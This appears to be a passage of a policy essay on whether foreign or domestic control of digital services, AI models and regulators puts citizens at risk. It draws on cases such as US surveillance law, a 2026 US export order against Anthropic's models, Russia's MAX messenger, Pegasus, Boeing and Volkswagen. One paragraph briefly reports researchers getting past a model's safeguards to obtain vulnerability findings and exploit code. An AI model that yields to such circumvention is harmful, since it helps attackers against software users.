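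Crypto's customers had also relied on nationality, in a way. They trusted the company as Swiss, while a law firm in Liechtenstein hid its real owners. But the customers were governments, and ordinary Argentines were not obviously worse off because Washington could read their dictators' telegrams. Some of those dictators were planning assassinations, and the CIA's history largely leaves out what the United States knew and whether it tried to stop them. The case is therefore better evidence that foreign control endangers state secrets than that it endangers citizens.

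### Weaker protection for foreigners' data

Once much of the world kept its messages with American firms, spies had less need to own a cipher company. American law protects foreigners' messages much less than Americans'. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican man's homes in Mexico. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must persuade a judge that the person is probably working for a foreign power. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an NSA analyst can target a foreigner abroad without asking a judge.

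In 2025 the NSA was using Section 702 to target roughly one in every 22,000 people outside the United States. That makes any one foreigner unlikely to be a target, but the figure excludes everyone who wrote to a target and whatever the NSA collects abroad by other means.

American police can also get foreigners' data through the CLOUD Act of 2018. Snow's *The myth of AI independence* points out that the act lets them demand data from American companies wherever the companies store it. They normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages. Still, an American court can order an American company to hand over a French patient's records from a data centre it runs outside Paris.

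In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft's French subsidiary, told French senators under oath that he couldn't guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. This was an honest description of American law, and would apply to any American supplier. He added that this had never happened and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded, but French citizens have little means of checking those claims.

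European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it will have protection essentially equivalent to what it has at home. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, has twice persuaded the EU's highest court to strike down a data agreement with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. Under the current agreement, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, the United States promises to limit its spying to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets Europeans take complaints to a review court inside the Justice Department.

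A European can complain without proving that anyone spied on her, which in principle gives her an advantage over the Americans whose lawsuit failed in 2013 for lack of such proof. But the court will never tell her whether she was under surveillance, only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy. The arrangement also depends on a presidential order, which a president can revoke alone.

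The agreement has survived so far. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, according to *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025). Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had challenged it, appealed. Then the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' promises under the agreement, need not be independent of the president. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb argues that this undermines the whole arrangement. Schrems, who founded noyb, announced another lawsuit in July, according to *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026).

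*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials on both sides were confident in the agreement in November despite the litigation. They run the agreement, so their confidence isn't much use as a forecast. The rulings of the EU's highest court are a better guide, and it has found American protection inadequate in both of the agreements it has ruled on.

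### The American export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two AI models. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

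The order didn't forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models kept working.

The order followed a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same code. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy reports that a senior White House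 official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to work with them.

The government stretched its legal powers. It relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the order's breadth as unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

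Selected American companies and agencies regained access first. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to them on 26 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

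Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A user in Lyon or Nairobi therefore has a model with limits that an American company worked out with the American government.

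America's allies got no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that a foreign government had just switched off the model that British hospitals had been piloting.

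The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the order "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He asked the Americans to share their best models and promised more money for French ones. He also warned that France wouldn't buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the danger of relying on a single provider to the 2008 financial crisis. The French AI and Digital Council wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical.

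The direct harm was probably small. Few people could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and older models could do most of the same work. The foreign politicians complained about their countries' dependence, not about harm to particular people. The order also had a respectable reason, since if a model really could help criminals break into hospitals, switching it off would protect French patients as well as American ones.

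Even so, this is some of the best evidence for the assumption. A government acted without warning or explanation against people who couldn't vote it out, and its closest allies couldn't persuade it to change course. A French government could also ban a French model, but it would have to answer to the French hospitals that lost access to it.

Besides domestic ownership, another way to avoid a repeat is to run a downloaded model. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, remained freely available for anyone in Britain to download throughout, and no foreign government could have switched off a hospital's own copy. Americans had a domestic supplier and a domestic government, but they lost Fable 5 for just as long as everyone else.

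### A prosecutor's email account

The United States has also sanctioned individual officials. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

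Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It says it was in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but has not made clear who disconnected him. The court itself may have done so to protect everyone else's access. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had promised to legally challenge any order to suspend its services in Europe. The court decided not to rely on that promise, and announced later in 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

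The case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the same court, is less disputed. He told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts after the United States sanctioned him in August 2025. He booked a hotel in France through Expedia, and the company cancelled the booking within hours. Guillou had broken no French law, and France objected to the sanctions, but it couldn't make the companies serve him.

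Americans in the same dispute had better protection. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from punishing two American human rights advocates for helping Khan's office, because punishing them would probably violate their right to free speech. Foreigners abroad can't rely on that right in an American court. This comparison is close to an ideal test of the assumption, since the same government made the same threat to both groups and its courts protected its own citizens.

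### Russia's national messenger

For many people in authoritarian states, the danger comes from their own government, and a foreign service can protect them from it. WhatsApp, owned by the American company Meta, had about 100 million users in Russia. It uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. Meta can see who contacts whom, but it can't hand over the contents of messages because it doesn't have them.

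In June 2025 Vladimir Putin signed a law to create a national messenger, and the government chose MAX, an app from the Russian technology company VK. Since September 2025 every new phone sold in Russia has had to come with MAX installed. The authorities blocked calls on WhatsApp in August 2025 and the whole service in February 2026. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, had refused to follow Russian law, and he recommended MAX.

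MAX launched without end-to-end encryption, and its privacy policy allows it to pass users' data to state bodies. Since 2018, Russian law has required messaging services to store the contents of messages for up to six months and give them to the FSB, the security service, on demand. These facts show what the FSB can get from MAX but not how often it asks, and Russian companies can't freely discuss such requests.

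VK's history gives little reason to expect restraint. In late 2013 the FSB asked Pavel Durov, who founded the company's main social network, for the personal data of people organising protests in Ukraine. Durov said he refused, and he lost his job as chief executive the following April. Russian courts have since convicted many people for their posts on the network. Vladimir Kiriyenko, who now runs VK, is the son of one of Putin's most senior aides.

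The Russian government has an argument for MAX. Fraudsters use WhatsApp to defraud Russians, and foreign companies have been slow to help the police. Russians have also been cut off from foreign services before, when Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in the country in March 2022. But the state did not need the ability to read private conversations to address these problems. MAX is much more dangerous than WhatsApp for a teacher in Kazan who opposes the war in Ukraine, because the Americans might learn whom she talks to, but the FSB can arrest her.

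Foreign ownership doesn't guarantee this kind of protection. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao's email account, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for sending abroad a government order about press coverage. In 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their Russian stores after officials threatened their local employees. WhatsApp protected Russians better because it encrypted their messages and Meta didn't hold them. A Russian app with the same encryption could have offered the same protection if the state had allowed one. Most people lost this protection when the government blocked WhatsApp.

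### Pegasus

Other cases mix foreign and domestic control, because a foreign company supplies the tool and the citizen's own government uses it. Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, with the approval of Israel's defence ministry. It can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The operator can then read messages, copy photographs and switch on the microphone. Encryption doesn't keep messages private from the operator, because Pegasus reads them on the phone, where they are decrypted for the owner.

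In 2019 Krzysztof Brejza was running the election campaign of Poland's main opposition party. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found that someone had hacked his phone with Pegasus spyware 33 times between April and October that year. State television broadcast doctored versions of text messages from his phone during the campaign, and his party lost. The government had bought Pegasus partly with 25 million złoty from a fund for victims of crime.

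Polish voters removed that government in 2023. In 2024, the new justice minister told parliament that the state had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of them were presumably real criminals. Without the change of government, Poles might never have learned the number.

Polish officials chose the targets, so Brejza's own state mainly controlled the program. A Pole who worried only about foreign control might have blamed Israel instead, because both the company and the export licence were Israeli. A Polish-made program would have been no better for Brejza, and it would have removed one possible check, since Israel could refuse to renew a licence.

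Some of the most effective resistance to NSO also came from abroad. WhatsApp sued it in California over attacks on about 1,400 users around the world. In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay $168 million, and the judge later reduced the award to about $4 million but barred the company from targeting WhatsApp again. An American company and court gave some protection to people whose own governments may have been spying on them.

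### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024 Americans learned that hackers had been inside their telephone networks, in some cases for a year or more. The US government says that the group, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, works for Chinese intelligence, but China denies it. The hackers broke into at least nine American telecoms companies, collected a huge number of call records, and listened to some conversations. Their targets included the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for office. By August 2025 the FBI had counted victims in 80 countries.

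They also reached the systems that phone companies use to carry out wiretaps for the police. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build their networks so that officials with a court order can listen in. Chinese spies with access to such a system could find out whom the FBI was watching and warn their own agents. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown hackers used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's equipment to listen to the prime minister and about 100 other people.

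The case therefore counts against both foreign and domestic governments. China had no right to break in, and Americans had no way to hold it to account. But some of what it broke into was wiretap access that Congress had ordered for domestic use. Police have good reasons for wiretaps, and the companies' weak security was probably a bigger cause of the intrusion than the 1994 law, since the hackers took much that was unrelated to wiretaps. Even so, a foreign government can gain control of a capability that a state builds to use on its own citizens. MAX creates a similar target in Russia for China or anyone else.

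American officials responded by advising people to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the FBI had complained about for years because it keeps the police out. This encryption would have protected Americans from Salt Typhoon and Russians from the FSB, regardless of who owned the network.

### Which harms are worse under foreign control

| Harm | By foreign controllers | By domestic controllers | Greater danger to most citizens |
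|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Crypto AG, Section 702, Salt Typhoon | Pegasus in Poland; what MAX allows | Domestic |
| Cut-off | The June 2026 order | Russia's block on WhatsApp | Foreign in democracies, domestic in autocracies |
| Manipulation | Russian election propaganda | Doctored messages on Polish television | Unclear, but probably domestic |
| Coercion | Sanctions on Khan and Guillou | Arrests over posts on VK | Domestic |

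Foreign spying is more common than it might seem from the table, but it usually hurts states, companies and a small number of people, such as diplomats and exiles. A foreign agency that reads an ordinary citizen's emails can seldom do anything to them.

For a democracy that depends on services hosted abroad, foreign control poses a greater risk of cut-offs than domestic control does. Democratic governments rarely block a major service, and courts can stop them when they do. Italy's data regulator restricted ChatGPT in 2023, for example, and it was back within about a month. Europe is badly exposed because it controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, according to the German economist Clemens Fuest, quoted by DW. In autocracies the danger is mostly domestic. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and people's own governments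 ordered most of them.

There is less evidence on manipulation. Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 election, and Facebook estimated that their posts might have reached 126 million people. But when Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter users who saw more of the Russian posts with those who saw fewer, they found no measurable effect on attitudes or voting. A foreign actor that owned the platform could do more than one that only posted on it, which is the worry about TikTok and about censorship in Chinese AI models. A home government has easier ways to reach voters. Poland's government, for example, had a television network.

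A state's power to coerce someone depends most on whether that person is within its reach. Guillou lost his hotel booking and his bank cards because of his rulings as a judge. That is a serious penalty, but he kept his job and his liberty. Shi Tao went to prison, and although an American company supplied some of the evidence, only the Chinese state could imprison him.

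## Regulatory capture and whether home regulators act for citizens

Home regulators are an important part of the case for domestic control. According to the principal-agent argument, a domestic firm will behave better than a foreign one because home regulators can inspect its records and seize its assets. This prediction fails under regulatory capture, when a regulator consistently favors the interests of the industry it oversees over those of the public. A home regulator may be especially prone to capture because the industry also brings jobs, tax revenue and prestige to the regulator's own country.

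### How an industry captures a regulator

Lobbying works partly because companies care more about a rule than any single citizen does. Suppose a safety rule would each year cost one company $50 million and save 100 million people $1 each. The rule would save twice as much as it costs. But the company could afford to spend millions fighting it, while few people would give up an evening to save a dollar, so officials will hear mostly from the company.

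Staff also move between regulators and firms. An official who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to fine it, and one who used to work there may share its view of what is reasonable. But a regulator that hired nobody from the industry might not understand what it was regulating.

That need for expertise leaves regulators relying on what firms choose to tell them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially exposed to regulatory capture, because the technology changes fast, the companies know much more than officials do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. It gives this as a reason to be wary of hasty regulation, since the biggest companies may end up shaping the rules.

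All of this can happen with foreign firms too, but national pride applies only to domestic ones. If a government promotes a company as a national champion, ministers may see a fine as an attack on local jobs and exports. Regulators in other countries don't have that reason to go easy on the company, and may even have a rival firm of their own to protect.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. They define it as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore define the public interest in terms that evidence could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the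 industry deliberately pushed for the change and plausibly caused a good part of it.

An industry can benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator, because the benefit may be a coincidence, a mistake or a side effect of a rule that also serves the public. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to have the new federal railway commission abolished. He predicted that it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, proves only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected.

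They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or entirely replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, industry influence makes the regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it. They suspect weak capture is common, and they accept that their demanding standard will miss some real cases.

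Capture by a home industry is easier to spot when foreign regulators have examined the same product, as they do with aircraft and cars.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

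The FAA has long appointed manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. By the end of the 737 MAX's certification, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled findings by the agency's own engineers after Boeing objected. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents who checked designs for the FAA reported undue pressure.

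On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

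| March 2019 | Regulator | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11th | China, then Indonesia | Grounded the MAX |
| 11th | United States | Told other countries that it was airworthy |
| 12th | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and others | Grounded it or closed their airspace to it |
| 13th | Canada, then the United States a few hours later | Grounded it |

The FAA knew the MAX best but was the last major regulator to ground it. In its defence, it said that it follows data and grounded the plane once satellite tracking and wreckage linked the two crashes. Some foreign regulators did act before they had much evidence. China was in a trade war with the United States and had a state-owned company building a rival jet, and Europe had Airbus. But Singapore and Australia had no rival aircraft to protect, and the FAA already had an alarming estimate from its own staff. Boeing's chief executive had phoned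 President Trump on 12 March to vouch for the plane.

Before the crashes, foreign regulators had done little better. The EU approved the MAX in 2017 largely by accepting the FAA's work. After the crashes, it insisted on its own review and let the MAX return in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Its conditions included letting pilots silence a false stall warning, which had distracted the crews in both crashes.

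By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence for capture is good but incomplete. Nobody disputes that safe planes are in the public interest, and Boeing had lobbied for more delegation. But Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a company can deceive a regulator without having captured it. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, because American airlines had an excellent safety record in those years and few people would have been safer with no FAA.

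Most of the people on the two flights were not Americans, and they relied on a foreign regulator that they couldn't vote out or call before a parliament, which is a point in favour of domestic control. But Americans flew on the same model of aircraft, and for about a day and a half after Singapore acted, their regulator protected them less than Singapore's protected Singaporeans. The American system then partly corrected itself. Congress forced Boeing and the FAA to hand over their emails, and in December 2020 it passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers.

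### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software ran the pollution controls in full only during tests, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

The discovery began with a small non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation. It expected diesels sold in America to be cleaner than those in Europe and paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three of them on the road. A BMW mostly met the standard, but a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times. After the results came out in May 2014, California's air regulator ran its own tests and rejected a series of technical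 excuses from Volkswagen. The company confessed in September 2015, after California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the next year's models.

The EU's own scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and in 2013 they raised the possibility of cheating software. EU law had banned such software for years, but a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no member state had looked for it before the American announcement. In Germany, carmakers chose and paid the laboratories that tested their cars. According to German newspapers, the head of the national vehicle authority once signed an email "with industry-friendly greetings". The state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of Volkswagen's votes, and its premier sits on the company's supervisory board.

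Germans suffered more from Volkswagen's emissions cheating than Americans. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues (2017) estimated that the excess pollution from affected cars sold in Germany between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 1,200 early deaths in Europe, 500 of them in Germany. An earlier estimate for the cars sold in the United States was 59 early deaths. But most American owners could sell their cars back to Volkswagen and receive an additional $5,100 to $10,000. German owners who joined a group settlement in 2020 got between €1,350 and €6,257 and kept their cars.

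American regulators have also pursued domestic companies, which suggests they weren't simply tougher on Volkswagen because it was foreign. In 1998 they reached a settlement worth about $1 billion with seven makers of lorry engines, most of them American, over similar cheating. In 2023 the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion penalty over defeat devices in pickup trucks. The United States had stricter limits, larger fines and regulators who had seen this kind of cheating before, and those probably explain as much as Volkswagen's nationality does.

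American regulators can also be slow with a domestic carmaker. The road safety agency twice decided not to formally investigate General Motors cars whose ignition switches could cut the engine and disable the airbags. The company eventually accepted that the fault had caused 124 deaths.

The Boeing and Volkswagen cases are famous partly because the companies' home regulators failed so badly. When a regulator quietly makes a domestic firm fix a product before anyone gets hurt, few people hear about it. The two cases are therefore not evidence of how often home regulators fail, but they do show that a foreign regulator can protect people when their own does not.

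### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the EU AI Act

By 2023 the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Act to include binding rules for general-purpose models. These are large models, like those behind ChatGPT, that companies use to build many different products. In November of that year, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

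France had a new AI company, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had become an adviser to Mistral and one of its founding shareholders, and he campaigned against strict rules. The French magazine *Capital* estimated that the stake he had bought for €176 was worth about €23 million on paper by that December. Aleph Alpha had just announced a funding round of more than $500 million, with backers including some of Germany's best-known companies. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models.

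The governments got only part of what they wanted. The December 2023 deal requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold few models had reached at the time.

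Both companies plainly intended to influence the law, and their governments adopted much of their position. It is less clear that this went against the public interest. French officials argued, and a citizen could reasonably agree, that heavy rules would cost a start-up proportionally more than they would cost Google, and so would leave Europeans even more dependent on American AI. American companies, including OpenAI, had also lobbied against strict rules, but they couldn't ask the French or German government to protect them as national champions.

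The two companies soon looked less like national champions. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had misled them by posing as an independent European alternative. Later that year Germany's Aleph Alpha moved away from competing to build the largest models, although Europeans had accepted somewhat weaker rules partly for its sake.

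### The fight over American state laws

American AI companies have spent far more on politics. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). These groups were super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and "dark money" groups, which don't name their donors. The companies spend less on lobbying the federal government directly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on it and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

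Much of the fight is over preemption, the federal override of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Trump administration then tried to bypass Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a team of government lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws, and threatened some of the federal broadband money for states with such laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement under which federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's.

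Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires telling people when AI is involved. The privacy group EPIC said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The industry has made less progress in Congress. A draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By 19 November the Democrat, Lori Trahan, was calling for a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place. Congress had not passed an override by the end of that month.

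Polls suggest that the public wants more regulation. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66 per cent supported more AI regulation and 12 per cent supported less. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted more. Navigator is a progressive project, but the non-partisan Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* similarly reports that 65 per cent say the government has done too little.

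The polls are less clear about who should write the rules. A survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes federal preemption of state rules, found three-to-one opposition to putting preemption in a defence bill. Yet 52 per cent in the Annenberg survey wanted the federal government to take the lead. These results are compatible, since a person can want strong federal rules and still object to Congress blocking state rules before writing its own.

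The industry's election spending bought surprisingly little. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival super PAC networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

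In South Carolina's Senate race in November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, but she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The cryptocurrency industry, which pioneered this kind of spending, also did badly. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the two industries' money in competitive races went to losers. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so many of the Republicans they backed might have lost anyway.

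The Colorado case comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. xAI deliberately challenged a state law, and the state then weakened it in the direction xAI wanted. But the Justice Department was also suing, and state politicians had their own doubts about the law, so it is hard to tell how much of the change xAI caused. In Washington, the companies' intent was obvious, but they had not yet won the law they wanted. Their disagreements with one another also make it difficult for any of them to capture Congress.

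### What policy experts say about AI companies

Money is the easiest kind of influence to count, but it may not be the most important. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which questions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academics, many of whom depend on the industry for funding. Nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven thought that officials defer to AI companies because of their prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

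The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that sacrificed some goals for others. A company that gets officials to spend a year discussing competition with China, for example, may never have to lobby against a privacy bill, because nobody will have drafted one. Researchers studying votes and donations would miss this kind of influence.

Seventeen interviews can't establish how common any of these methods is, and the experts gave opinions rather than measuring effects on policy. The study is best read as a list of ways capture might happen. A domestic company could probably use several of them, including prestige and access to officials, more easily than a foreign one.

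### Whose preferences American policy follows

If American policy mostly followed the wishes of business and the rich, regulatory capture would be a symptom of a wider problem. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known test of this idea in 2014. According to The Journalist's Resource, they studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that national surveys had asked people to support or oppose between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, who stood in for the economic elite. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

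Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted what the government did when considered separately. They then put all three into one statistical model to estimate the influence of each while holding the others constant. The affluent scored 0.76, interest groups 0.56 and average citizens 0.03, with higher numbers meaning more influence. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four-fifths did. Support among average citizens made almost no difference to how often a change was adopted.

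Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found in the same data that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or about 90 per cent. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent, or roughly 98 questions to 87. That difference could easily be due to chance.

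Bashir (2015) raised the related objection that when two groups' preferences move together so closely, a statistical model struggles to separate their effects and can badly understate the influence of one of them. Together, the three groups' measured preferences also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in what the government did.

Gilens and Page answered that citizens who get what they want only because the rich want it too don't have much power. They have a point, since those citizens have no protection once the rich want something else. But the evidence that the middle class loses when it disagrees with the rich is weaker than the 0.03 implies. The finding about interest groups has drawn less criticism, and it matters more for capture because those groups include companies and their trade associations.

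The data end in 2002 and cover national policy in general, so they can't establish what will happen with AI. In polls, majorities in both parties want more AI regulation, but the headline results don't show whether the richest tenth of Americans agree. If they do, ordinary citizens may get the rules they want even with little influence of their own.

### Whether regulators are harsher on foreign firms

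A government that is soft on its own firms may also be too hard on foreign ones. That would also hurt citizens, who would pay more or lose access to good products, and it would make foreign firms look worse than they are. American politicians have accused the EU of this since at least 2001, when the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the US Justice Department had cleared it.

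Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018), in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, tested the accusation on more than 5,000 mergers that companies reported to the Commission between 1990 and 2014. After allowing for differences such as deal size and industry, they found no evidence that the Commission challenged mergers more often when the buyer was foreign, as a protectionist regulator would. If anything, it was slightly less likely to challenge a foreign buyer.

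An earlier study by Nihat Aktas, Eric de Bodt and Richard Roll (2007) reached a different conclusion from share prices in the 1990s. If a merger would create a more efficient competitor, consumers should benefit and rivals' shares should fall on the announcement. Aktas and colleagues found that the Commission was more likely to intervene against a foreign company's merger when it threatened to do more harm to European rivals. Their sample was much smaller and covered only the Commission's first decade of merger control, so the later study deserves more weight. But an average over 5,000 mergers, most of which raised no concerns, could hide bias in a few important ones. Companies may also never propose a deal they expect the Commission to block.

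The result may not apply to other regulators. The Commission answers to many governments, and a German carmaker or a French bank is a national champion to only one of them. In *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?*, Bradford (2023) asks whether the Commission's record will last as governments become keener on industrial policy. A severe test came in 2019, when Germany's Siemens and France's Alstom wanted to merge their train businesses to compete with a giant Chinese manufacturer. Both governments pressed for approval, but the Commission blocked the merger because it would probably have raised prices for railways and their passengers. Within two weeks, the French and German economy ministers proposed letting national governments override such decisions.

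## TikTok in the United States before and after its change of owner

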